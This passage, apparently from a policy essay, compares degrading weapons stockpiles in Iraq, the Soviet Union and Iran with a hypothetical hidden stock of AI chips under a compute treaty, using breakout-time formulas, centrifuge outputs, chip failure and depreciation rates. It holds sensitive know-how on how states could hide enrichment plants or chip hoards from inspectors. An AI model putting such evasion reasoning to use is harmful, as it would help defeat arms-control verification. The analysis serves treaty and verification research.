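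Production capacity deteriorates too. Under sanctions, parts corroded and spares ran short, and many Iraqi chemical plants were still running at less than half capacity in 2003. But UN monitoring required Iraq to track all its important dual-use equipment, and the resulting inventory would have helped the regime gather that equipment quickly for a weapons program.

### The old munitions

From May 2004 the Iraq Survey Group recovered 53 chemical munitions, all apparently made before the 1991 war. It identified 41 as artillery rockets from a depot at Khamisiyah, most of them broken or burned. The first two still held liquid containing sarin, cyclosarin and their breakdown products, but too little to do much harm. Four intact rockets from a later batch tested positive for nerve agent but had no measurable liquid left. Another eleven munitions were mustard shells, which contained residue or traces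 at most. Ten of these had ruptured internal tubes, so someone had probably tried to destroy or drain them.

The remaining munition was a binary sarin shell from the late 1980s. Insurgents planted it beside the road to Baghdad's airport, probably thinking it was an ordinary high-explosive shell. After it went off, investigators measured sarin at a concentration of 40 percent. The ingredients had lasted about fifteen years because nobody had mixed them. The roadside blast mixed and spread them poorly.

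The Survey Group expected more old munitions to turn up. It had examined roughly a tenth of Iraq's vast supply of conventional ammunition, and it could not rule out a few large caches.

Shelf life affected which missing weapons the inspectors needed to worry about. UNMOVIC could not account for about 40 tonnes of sarin in some 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs, but it had almost certainly become useless. UNMOVIC was more concerned about 550 missing mustard shells, which held only a couple of tonnes in total. Most Iraqi officials said the shells had burned in an accident. One former minister said Iraq had kept them for future use, and an Iraqi commission suggested the number came from careless bookkeeping. The missing sarin mattered less each year even though no one found it, whereas North Korea's missing plutonium is still as dangerous as it was in 1992.

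### The Soviet plants that waited for a war

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Around the same time, its leaders decided to build a new and larger secret program. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, an organization of about 40 research and production sites that did real civilian biotechnology and provided cover for the military work. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the defense ministry funded Biopreparat and a lieutenant general ran it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the program had violated the convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Russian officials have since gone back to calling the program defensive.

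Biopreparat had six mothballed plants that would make and load biological weapons during a mobilization for total war, which planners called the "special time". The plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, specialized in anthrax. Builders started work in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology factory called Progress, which supplied heat, electricity and some of the specialists. The staff, which grew to about 800 by 1991, developed and tested production methods, but the plant never ran at full capacity.

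Western experts estimated that Stepnogorsk, once mobilized, could produce 300 metric tons of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. The plant's design figures suggest some caution about this estimate. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that one production cycle lasted three days and yielded 1.5 tons of concentrate. Running cycles back to back for ten months would yield about 150 tons, so the 300-ton estimate probably assumes that cycles overlapped. The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan’s Stepnogorsk* gives 300 tons as the capacity for a full year.

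The ten months also begin only after mobilization, and the time to bring the plant out of reserve is much less certain. With trained staff on site and power from next door, the plant could presumably have started in far less than the two years Iraq would have needed for nerve agent.

### What the defectors knew

The best-known witness is Kanatjan Alibekov, who became director of Stepnogorsk at the end of 1983 and later moved to the United States, where he goes by Ken Alibek. In a passage that The Caspian Post quotes, he recalls an order to turn a "sleepy facility" into a munitions plant that would eventually replace Sverdlovsk. Sverdlovsk was the military site where an accidental release of anthrax killed about 70 people in 1979. Zilinskas also writes that the Soviet Union moved production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk soon after the accident.

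Bozheyeva and colleagues put more emphasis on the plant's role as a reserve. In their account, specialists and equipment arrived from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, but full production never followed. Both accounts can be true if Stepnogorsk took over Sverdlovsk's wartime role without matching its peacetime output. The map in Alibek's memoir, *Biohazard*, has one symbol for plants that the government would activate in wartime and another for production sites.

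The reasons for the standby system are harder to establish. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. The official documents remain classified, and the military officers who ran the program have only denied it. People like Alibek are therefore far more reliable sources on what they built than on why the leadership wanted it.

The Soviet Union had stockpiles as well. Alibek says in his memoir that the army aimed to keep 20 tons of smallpox and 20 tons of plague in its arsenals under annual quotas. Those amounts rest largely on his word. There is physical evidence of the anthrax stockpile. In 1988 the Soviet army buried more than 100 tons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, and samples taken there years later still contained live spores. Zilinskas lists nine agents that Soviet scientists had turned into weapons by the early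 1970s, but this does not show that all nine were stored in quantity. Stepnogorsk had refrigerated bunkers for biological agents beside a railway spur, so its designers evidently planned to store some of what it made.

### Does perishability explain standby production?

Degradation in storage explains some of Iraq's behavior between 1988 and 1990 but very little else in the two cases. Stepnogorsk, a Soviet standby plant, specialized in anthrax, whose hardy spores made it one of the agents that least needed such a plant. Plague bacteria form no spores and are much more fragile, but if Alibek is right, the Soviet army kept tons of them in its arsenals. A government can maintain a stock of a weapon that spoils by replacing it often, provided that it can afford to and nobody is inspecting.

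Secrecy is a more convincing explanation for the Soviet plants. An idle fermentation plant beside a civilian factory has an innocent explanation, whereas a bunker full of loaded bombs obviously violates the convention. Standby plants also save money because they can share buildings, power and staff with civilian industry. They fit Soviet doctrine too. A total war might use more agent than the army could sensibly store, and Soviet planners assigned wartime production to civilian factories in many industries, even for durable equipment such as tanks. Perishability would have strengthened all these reasons, but the Soviet Union could have built Stepnogorsk even if anthrax did not degrade in storage.

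The delay in standby production is also a serious disadvantage. A government that fears a surprise attack may not have three to six months to make mustard agent. Other states may notice the preparations and respond, as they might to a breakout from declared nuclear facilities. The plant also needs continuous support. When Moscow stopped paying for Stepnogorsk after the Soviet collapse, many of the specialists left. Kazakhstan struggled to pay for heat and power, and in 1995 it cut off funds for converting the plant to civilian work. Most of the equipment then sat almost untouched for years.

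Sarin decays chemically and plague bacteria die, so these weapons become less effective in storage, while an old AI chip that still works loses value only relative to newer chips. UNMOVIC could largely dismiss Iraq's missing sarin without considering what weapons its neighbors had, but inspectors could not dismiss a missing cluster of old chips without considering what chips others had.

Iraq already had many of the people and machines it would have needed to make more chemical weapons, whereas most governments would have to keep buying AI chips from someone else to renew a secret stock.

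## Iran: breakout time and covert procurement

Uranium lasts almost indefinitely, but the gas centrifuges that Iran used for enrichment break down and go out of date. Iran's engineers spent years replacing an unreliable early model with better ones. By the spring of 2025, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week. That June, Israeli and American bombing wrecked its known enrichment plants, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium already close to weapons grade.

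### How analysts calculate breakout time

For uranium, analysts usually define breakout time as only the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, reports that before the 2025 strikes, estimates of the additional time Iran would need to build the weapon ranged from a few months to two years.

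A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. In natural uranium, only about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. If the process lost none of them, enriching to 5 percent would leave those 7 atoms in a group of 140. At 60 percent they would be in a group of 12, and at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, in a group of 8. Most of the work therefore comes at the beginning, and going from 60 to 90 percent takes very little more.

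Analysts measure this work in separative work units, or SWU. In the simplest calculation,

breakout time = work needed / (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each).

The more enriched the starting uranium is, the less work the plant has to do. The size of the stock determines how many weapons the plant can make before it has to start from less enriched uranium. Iran Watch calculates that one weapon requires about 33 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or 427 kilograms enriched to 5 percent.

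Iran Watch's main example is a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges of Iran's three most common advanced models. Iran Watch calculates how long the plant would take to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, and dividing by five gives the times for one. The last column applies the same method to an equal number of IR-1s, Iran's earliest model, at their historical output of 0.8 SWU a year each.

| Starting material | Work for one weapon | Advanced centrifuges | IR-1 centrifuges |
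|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 3,893 SWU | 99 days | 567 days |
| Enriched up to 5% | 1,197 SWU | 30 days | 174 days |
| Enriched up to 60% | 112 SWU | 3 days | 16 days |

Switching to the advanced centrifuges makes the plant almost 6 times faster, but switching from natural uranium to uranium enriched to 60 percent makes it 35 times faster. A country with poor centrifuges and highly enriched uranium can therefore break out sooner than one with good centrifuges and natural uranium. These times are minimums because they assume the plant already exists and runs perfectly.

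### The deal that bought a year

Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and was running half of them. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, estimated for the Washington Institute that the running machines could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon in six to seven months from natural uranium, or in three months from Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. With all 18,000 running, starting from the enriched stock would have taken four to six weeks.

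Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with six major powers to limit every term in the calculation. It could use only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level. Most of its existing enriched uranium left the country. By mid-November 2015 Iran had dismantled more than 4,500 centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the deal was intended to ensure a breakout time of at least one year, for at least ten years, if Iran used its declared plants.

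A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The IAEA's 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, puts the work needed to make each kilogram from natural uranium at 170 SWU, or about 4,700 SWU in all. At 0.8 to 1 SWU each a year, 5,060 IR-1s would need 11 to 14 months. Starting with the permitted 300 kilograms of gas would shorten this to between 9 and 12 months. A real plant would probably run less smoothly than the spreadsheet's ideal one, so a year was a reasonable estimate.

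President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts. By March 2022 a State Department official put the breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week."

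Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. Their estimate is zero rather than the official week mostly because the official estimates count the time needed to reach weapons grade.

State Department officials said that returning to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Inspectors can watch a country ship out its uranium and dismantle its machines, but those steps do not remove what its engineers have learned.

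Iran stayed within about a week of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium for roughly three years and, as far as anyone has shown, did not break out. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. A short breakout time can therefore be useful to a government as a threat or in negotiations, even if it never breaks out. But it leaves other states very little time to respond. Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month, so Iran could in principle have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb between two visits. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, and they attacked before any breakout had occurred.

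### Centrifuges that break and go out of date

The IR-1 centrifuge, copied from a design that Iran had obtained through the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, was fragile. Iran normally replaced up to 10 percent of its centrifuges a year, the journalist Kim Zetter reports in a history of the Stuxnet computer attack on them. At that rate, the 5,060 IR-1s allowed under the deal would have needed up to about 500 replacements a year. The negotiators planned for this by letting Iran take spares from its surplus centrifuges, which it had stored under IAEA monitoring.

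Later centrifuges did far more work per machine than the IR-1. Iran Watch assumes 4 SWU a year for the IR-2m and IR-4, and 6.6 for the IR-6, about eight times the IR-1's output. By its count, Iran was running about 10,700 of these advanced centrifuges just before the June 2025 war. Together they could do roughly 49,000 SWU a year, about 12 times as much as the 5,060 IR-1s the deal had permitted.

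The gain mattered most where space was limited, as in Iran's underground plant at Fordow. In 2024 Iran told the IAEA that it would install eight cascades, or linked groups, of IR-6s there. Albright (2024) estimated that these roughly 1,400 machines would increase the plant's capacity by a factor of about 3.6. On June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA that it also intended to replace the IR-1s in six Fordow cascades with IR-6s.

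Iran Watch calls the IR-1 "largely obsolete". It is obsolete because a plant full of IR-1s is larger and slower than one with newer centrifuges, which gives other states more chance to find it and more time to stop it. If Iran had faced no inspectors and no threat of attack, it could have made a bomb with IR-1s and waited the extra months. An AI chip in a race becomes obsolete in a different way, because it loses value when rivals get better chips. An IR-1 is no less useful to Iran when France or the United States has a better centrifuge, and the uranium it enriches is just as good.

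### Buying the parts

Advanced centrifuges also need better materials. Henderson notes that one component is made of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, in the IR-2m and of carbon fiber in the IR-4. Export controls cover both materials. Unlike uranium, centrifuges therefore made Iran depend on foreign suppliers, or at least on materials it had stored or learned to make.

The 2015 deal created a legal way to buy such goods, called the procurement channel. A state whose company wanted to sell Iran a controlled item had to submit a proposal. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, explains that a working group of the deal's members reviewed the proposal and made a recommendation, and the UN Security Council made the final decision. The channel covered goods for Iran's permitted nuclear work and also dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could help a nuclear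 program. A second analysis for the Washington Institute says that negotiators created the channel because of Iran's past behavior, to make potentially nuclear-related imports visible.

Few sellers used the procurement channel. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's organization, counted 16 proposals from the deal's start in January 2016 until mid-June 2017. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) describes the review of another 13 proposals from three states. The working group recommended eight of them for approval, the sponsors withdrew two, and three were still pending. The United States stopped taking part in May 2018. The remaining members told the UN Security Council (2025) that they still supported the channel, but the deal is now effectively dead.

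These numbers may be low because Iran wanted little, because foreign companies feared American sanctions, or because Iranian buyers bought outside the channel. Public evidence about such purchases is patchy. Germany's domestic intelligence service reported many Iranian attempts to buy sensitive goods in 2015, including nuclear technology, and far fewer nuclear-related attempts in 2016, once the deal was in force. If that pattern held elsewhere, Iran cut back its covert buying when it had a legal route and a limit on how many centrifuges it could run.

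Iran clearly got enough centrifuge materials from somewhere after 2021. Iran Watch infers from the numbers installed that Iran built at least 13,000 advanced centrifuges between February 2021 and May 2025, about 3,000 a year. Inspectors had no access to the workshops in those years, and the IAEA says it can never fully reconstruct how many machines Iran made. If Iran had produced 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at declared plants, it would have had more than 1,300 in reserve. The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and nobody outside Iran knows whether such a reserve exists.

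Repeated purchases raise the risk of exposure, but if inspectors lose access for a few years, they can no longer say how much equipment a state has.

### Fordow and the choice to build in secret

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran had notified the IAEA only days earlier. The plant, Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

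A state that breaks out from a declared plant has to work fast. It can work more slowly in a secret plant, but then it has to hide the construction, the centrifuges, the staff and the uranium. The one-year breakout time in the 2015 nuclear deal applied only to declared plants, so it gave no direct assurance against another secret plant like the one Iran had built at Fordow.

The two routes also overlap, since a secret plant needs a supply of uranium. If Iran took it from the declared stock, inspectors would find it missing and other states would start looking for it. Starting from natural uranium would avoid this but take much longer. With about 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Fordow would have needed about a year and a half to make enough material for one weapon this way. Better centrifuges later made a plant of that size far more useful for cheating. In 2020 the Institute for Science and International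 Security estimated a breakout time of only 3.1 months for a covert plant with 3,000 IR-2ms.

Iran Watch assumes that each day of covert work carries some risk, because an insider might talk or someone might make a mistake. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5 percent a month. In Iran Watch's example of the 3,132-centrifuge plant, enriching natural uranium for five weapons takes about 16 months, which gives a 57 percent chance of exposure. Starting with 60 percent uranium, it takes two weeks, and the chance is under 3 percent. By keeping Iran's stock small and barely enriched, the 2015 deal also made a secret plant riskier, even though inspectors could not count its centrifuges.

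Iran and the IAEA have disagreed about whether an undeclared construction site breaks the rules. Under the current version of the IAEA's reporting rule, a state must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a new nuclear facility. The older version required this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the current version in 2021, although the agency insists that it remains binding, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

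On June 12, 2025, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that morning and they never went. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that the attackers also targeted.

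### The uranium that inspectors cannot verify

The attacks of June 13 to 24, 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA estimates that when the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. By the agency's yardstick, this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms enriched up to 5 percent.

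On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the agency in a letter that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. It has received no such declaration and cannot say how much of the uranium remains or where it is.

Repeated attempts to restore inspections have failed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran took no steps to carry them out and ended the agreement in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The United States and Israel attacked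 Iran again on February 28.

By June, Iran appeared to be sealing in its uranium by collapsing tunnels and mining the access points, according to a CNN report relayed in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). American intelligence sources told CNN that this would complicate any plan to remove the material and could help Iran claim that it could not reach the uranium either. That month, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum of understanding with the United States that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report.

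The stock was still unverified in mid-November 2026. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the first attacks, and Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a November 19 meeting of the agency's board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling."

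### What the stock is worth without the machines

Before the bombing, Iran's centrifuges had completed 97 percent of the work of turning natural uranium into weapons-grade uranium. The resulting uranium, enriched to 60 percent, in effect stores that work, so destroying the centrifuges did not undo it. Because the uranium keeps so well, Iran can wait years before digging it out.

Iran would also need few centrifuges to finish. At Iran Watch's assumed output, a single cascade of 174 IR-6s could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in about five weeks. That is less than 1 percent of the more than 20,000 centrifuges of all types that Iran had before the war. Nearly 4,000 of the advanced ones were installed but not running when the attacks began, which made them less vulnerable to a sudden loss of power, and some may be salvageable. In July 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges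 into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Israel believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into deep tunnels the previous autumn. That claim comes from a government at war with Iran, and inspectors have not been able to check it.

The breakout formula also shows why negotiators should care at least as much about Iran's enriched uranium as about its centrifuges. If Iran lost the 60 percent uranium and had to start from its 5 percent stock, the same centrifuges would need almost 11 times as long to produce enough for a weapon. If it lost all its enriched uranium, they would need 35 times as long. Destroying about 97 percent of the centrifuges would cause the same delay as removing all the enriched uranium. In October 2026 Vice President Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity. Such a reduction would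 do much less to prevent a bomb if the 60 percent uranium stayed in Iran.

Iran would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon, and it has lost more than centrifuges. The strikes damaged the facilities at Isfahan that would turn enriched gas into metal and hit workshops that made centrifuge parts. Israel also killed several senior nuclear scientists. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program so thoroughly that a new secret plant, or even an attempt to reopen the tunnels, might bring another attack. Iran Watch therefore estimates that, once secret sites are ready, enriching enough uranium for a small arsenal could take anywhere from less than a month, if Iran recovered most of its uranium and some of its centrifuges, to several years, if it recovered little or nothing.

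Iran can repair or replace its centrifuges, and at its earlier pace it built enough for a new cascade about every three weeks. Its enriched uranium will still be useful when it does. The owner of a hidden stock of AI chips has no comparable stored product unless it has already trained a model, so the value of the stock depends on what the chips can still do.

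## A hidden stock of AI chips while chip technology keeps improving

Suppose a government hid 200,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold by then at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the hidden chips would have been about 1 percent of the total. Few states could hide so many. Koopmanschap and Barten worried about secret facilities of up to half that size. But 1 percent is a convenient figure, and a smaller hoard would lose value at the same rates.

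Some of the chips would fail. New chips would make the same computing power cheaper to buy, and rivals would build so much more that the hoard became a tiny part of the world's total. If recent trends lasted for five years, the results would be roughly these:

| | When hidden | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips still working, if they run constantly | 200,000 | 166,000 | 125,000 |
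| Cost of buying the same computing power new | $5.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Share of world computing power, if every chip still works | 1% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| Time the working chips need for a 10^27 FLOP training run | 73 days | 88 days | 117 days |

A state that wanted to get ahead of its rivals would have almost nothing left after five years. A state that only wanted to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in some proposed treaties, would have to wait six weeks longer for it. (The last row uses Parshall's assumption that an H100 achieves 40 percent of its top speed with 8-bit numbers.)

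### How often chips fail

AI chips run hot, and some burn out. Shine's *AI’s US$400b problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent among chips used to train its Llama model. At that rate, 62 percent of a hoard would survive five years of constant use, and half would survive a little over seven. The rate of permanent losses may be lower, because training is about the hardest use a chip can have and a fault that interrupts a training run does not always destroy the chip.

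Parshall assumes that a technician has to visit each group of 16 chips about once a year. That is about six visits a year for every hundred chips, which is close to Meta's rate, although a visit might only involve a fan or a cable. A stock of 200,000 chips would need 12,500 visits a year, and every technician who made one would know that the chips existed.

Other estimates of physical life are longer. One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects AI chips to break down after five to ten years of use. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running.

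These figures are for chips in use. A chip in a dry, sealed crate avoids the heat and current that wear it out, so it should fail much less often, though damp or rough handling could still damage it. If storage destroyed 1 percent of the chips each year, which is only a guess, about 95 percent would survive five years.

Stored chips do no computing, yet they become obsolete as fast as chips in use. A government that stores chips keeps their computing power but gives up the years in which they would have been most competitive. If it runs them, it needs electricity, cooling, technicians and spare parts, which give inspectors more to find.

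### How quickly new chips get cheaper

Parshall puts the current improvement in price-performance at 1.37-fold a year. After *t* years, the computing power of an old chip therefore costs

1 / 1.37^*t*

of what it cost originally. That is half after 2.2 years and 21 percent after five.

Epoch AI has published both a slower and a faster estimate. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, the cost of the same performance would fall to 25 percent of its original level after five years. For the chips that customers bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar improved faster, by 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. That rate would halve the cost in 1.7 years and reduce it to 14 percent in five.

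The improvement was very uneven. Until the middle of 2024, a dollar bought about 6 percent more computing power each year. Then customers switched to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, and the amount a dollar bought began roughly doubling each year. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much computing power when spent on the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, as on an H100. If a government had bought a hoard of chips in early 2023, the cost of replacing its computing power would have fallen only slightly for a year and a half, and then by more than half.

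New H100s did not become much cheaper in the meantime. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. Instead, customers mostly stopped ordering them, and sales of H100s and the closely related H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

These estimates use each chip's theoretical top speed, but real performance depends on the software, the memory and the task. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

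Replacement cost matters to a government hoarding chips only if it expects to be able to buy replacements. A government confident that it could still buy chips in secret in five years can wait and get almost five times as much for its money. If it instead expects the treaty to cut off its supply, future prices are irrelevant, and today's chips may be the only ones it will ever get.

### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

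The hidden stock's share of world computing power falls much faster than its replacement cost. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year, a stock that starts at 1 percent of the total falls to 1 / 2.5² = 0.16 percent in two years.

That estimate is for new chips, but the hoard's share depends on the total, which can grow at a different rate. After a surge in sales like the one in 2023, the total can grow faster than sales for a while because there were so few older chips. If sales then grow steadily, the total's growth rate approaches theirs. That seems to be happening. The total tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the 1 percent share falls to 0.15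 percent in two years, and at threefold growth it falls to 0.11 percent. Even the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019 would leave less than 0.2 percent.

The five-year figure is far less certain. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers could keep up their recent pace for long without dramatic changes in the economy. If chipmakers kept selling at their 2025 rate, about 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the hoard would be 0.23 percent of the world total after five years, more than twenty times the figure in the table.

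Better chips account for less than half of this dilution. Old chips lose value mainly because rivals keep buying more chips. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and the average dollar has bought about 49 percent more computing power each year, which together give growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If chip technology stopped improving but the total still grew 1.7-fold a year because of spending, a 1 percent share would fall to 0.35 percent in two years.

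Comparing a hidden stock of chips with a single rival's computing power is more useful than calculating its share of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents available at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A hidden stock of 200,000 would have gone from twice OpenAI's computing power to about an eighth of it in two years. But its owner could still do anything with those chips that OpenAI could have done with them in 2023, and could also use today's methods.

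A government could try to keep its share by secretly buying more chips. To hold 1 percent of a total growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need 1.25 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. It would have to add about a million in two years, then almost two million more the year after. Epoch AI's median estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Covert buying can replace broken chips and enlarge a hoard, but it would have to accelerate every year to keep up with rivals who buy openly.

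### How long a secret training run is worth continuing

Progress also limits how long a state in a race should spend on one training run. Suppose it has to finish by a deadline *D* years away. If it waits *s* years before starting, it can use better equipment and methods, but it has less time. If progress runs at a continuous rate *g*, the effective amount of training is proportional to

e^(*gs*) × (*D* − *s*).

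This is largest when the remaining time, *D* − *s*, equals 1/*g*. A longer run would lose to one that started later.

Parshall adds up the growth rates of price-performance (currently 1.37-fold a year), algorithms (3-fold) and spending (3.5-fold) to get *g*. This makes *g* about 2.7, and the longest run worth starting lasts about four and a half months. Price-performance contributes only 12 percent of *g*, and algorithms and spending contribute the rest. A hoarder can use better algorithms on its old chips.

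The formula fits a developer who can choose when to buy equipment. The owner of a fixed hoard gets no better hardware by waiting, so it has more reason to start at once, though it may not win. The 200,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run well within four and a half months, both when new and after five years, but five years on, rivals would probably be doing much larger runs.

### Which jobs an old chip can no longer do

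Most of the differences between chip generations make an old chip more expensive to use without making it useless. The main exception is memory. Nvidia's published specifications for three successive generations are approximately these:

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
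| Shortest floating-point format with its own circuits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Operations per unit of energy, compared with the A100 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

To do the same computation as a faster chip, a slow chip must run longer or share the work with other chips. About seven A100s match one B200 on 16-bit arithmetic, if the software can divide the work among them efficiently.

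Energy use is a more serious problem for a cheater than for a cloud company, because it makes a hidden facility easier for inspectors to notice as well as raising its electricity bill. By Parshall's figures, an H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so 200,000 of them would need about 320 megawatts. Air-cooled B200 servers with the same computing power would need about 200 megawatts. Parshall thinks newer chips would help a cheater only a little overall, because the most efficient designs need specialized liquid cooling.

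Number formats matter less to the value of hidden chips than they might seem to. Developers have found that AI models work well with less precise numbers, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. An older chip without circuits for a short format can usually convert the numbers to a longer one and do the calculation more slowly. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips says that developers have already shortened the common formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go further. Future chips will therefore have to improve in other ways, so a chip hidden today may become outdated somewhat more slowly than the A100 did.

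Too little memory can make a job impossible, because the chips must be able to hold the model. In a large data center, the operator can solve this by spreading the model over more chips. In the kind of distributed training that Parshall studies, each group of chips has to hold its own copy. He estimates that a 10^27 FLOP run on groups of 16 chips would take about 1,300 groups if memory were unlimited, but almost 34,000 if each group had only 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. With groups of 128 chips, the equivalent memory limit raises the number only from 174 to 193. A hoard of old chips is therefore much less useful in tiny scattered groups, which would be hardest to find, than in fewer, larger ones.

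Memory also limits AI agents, which have to keep a lot of text at hand during long tasks. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move data to slower storage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. A hoard of H100s with 1 percent of the world's computing power at the start of that year would have ended it with 0.38 percent. If the hoard had also started with 1 percent of the capacity to run agents, it would have ended with about 0.22 percent of that capacity.

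Over the longer run, though, memory, the feature most likely to exclude an old chip from a job, has improved more slowly than speed. An older Epoch AI analysis on Longterm Wiki found that memory capacity doubled about every four years and computing speed every 2.3 years.

Developers stop using chips for their largest projects long before the chips stop working. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. For the five designs since 2017 that developers had apparently stopped using for frontier models, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Five designs is a small sample, and publication often comes weeks or months after training ends. More importantly, these developers had access to newer chips. A government that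 didn't might keep training on its old chips for as long as they worked.

### The dispute over depreciation

If chips lose their value within two or three years, the companies that own millions of them should be in trouble. Investors argued about this in late 2025.

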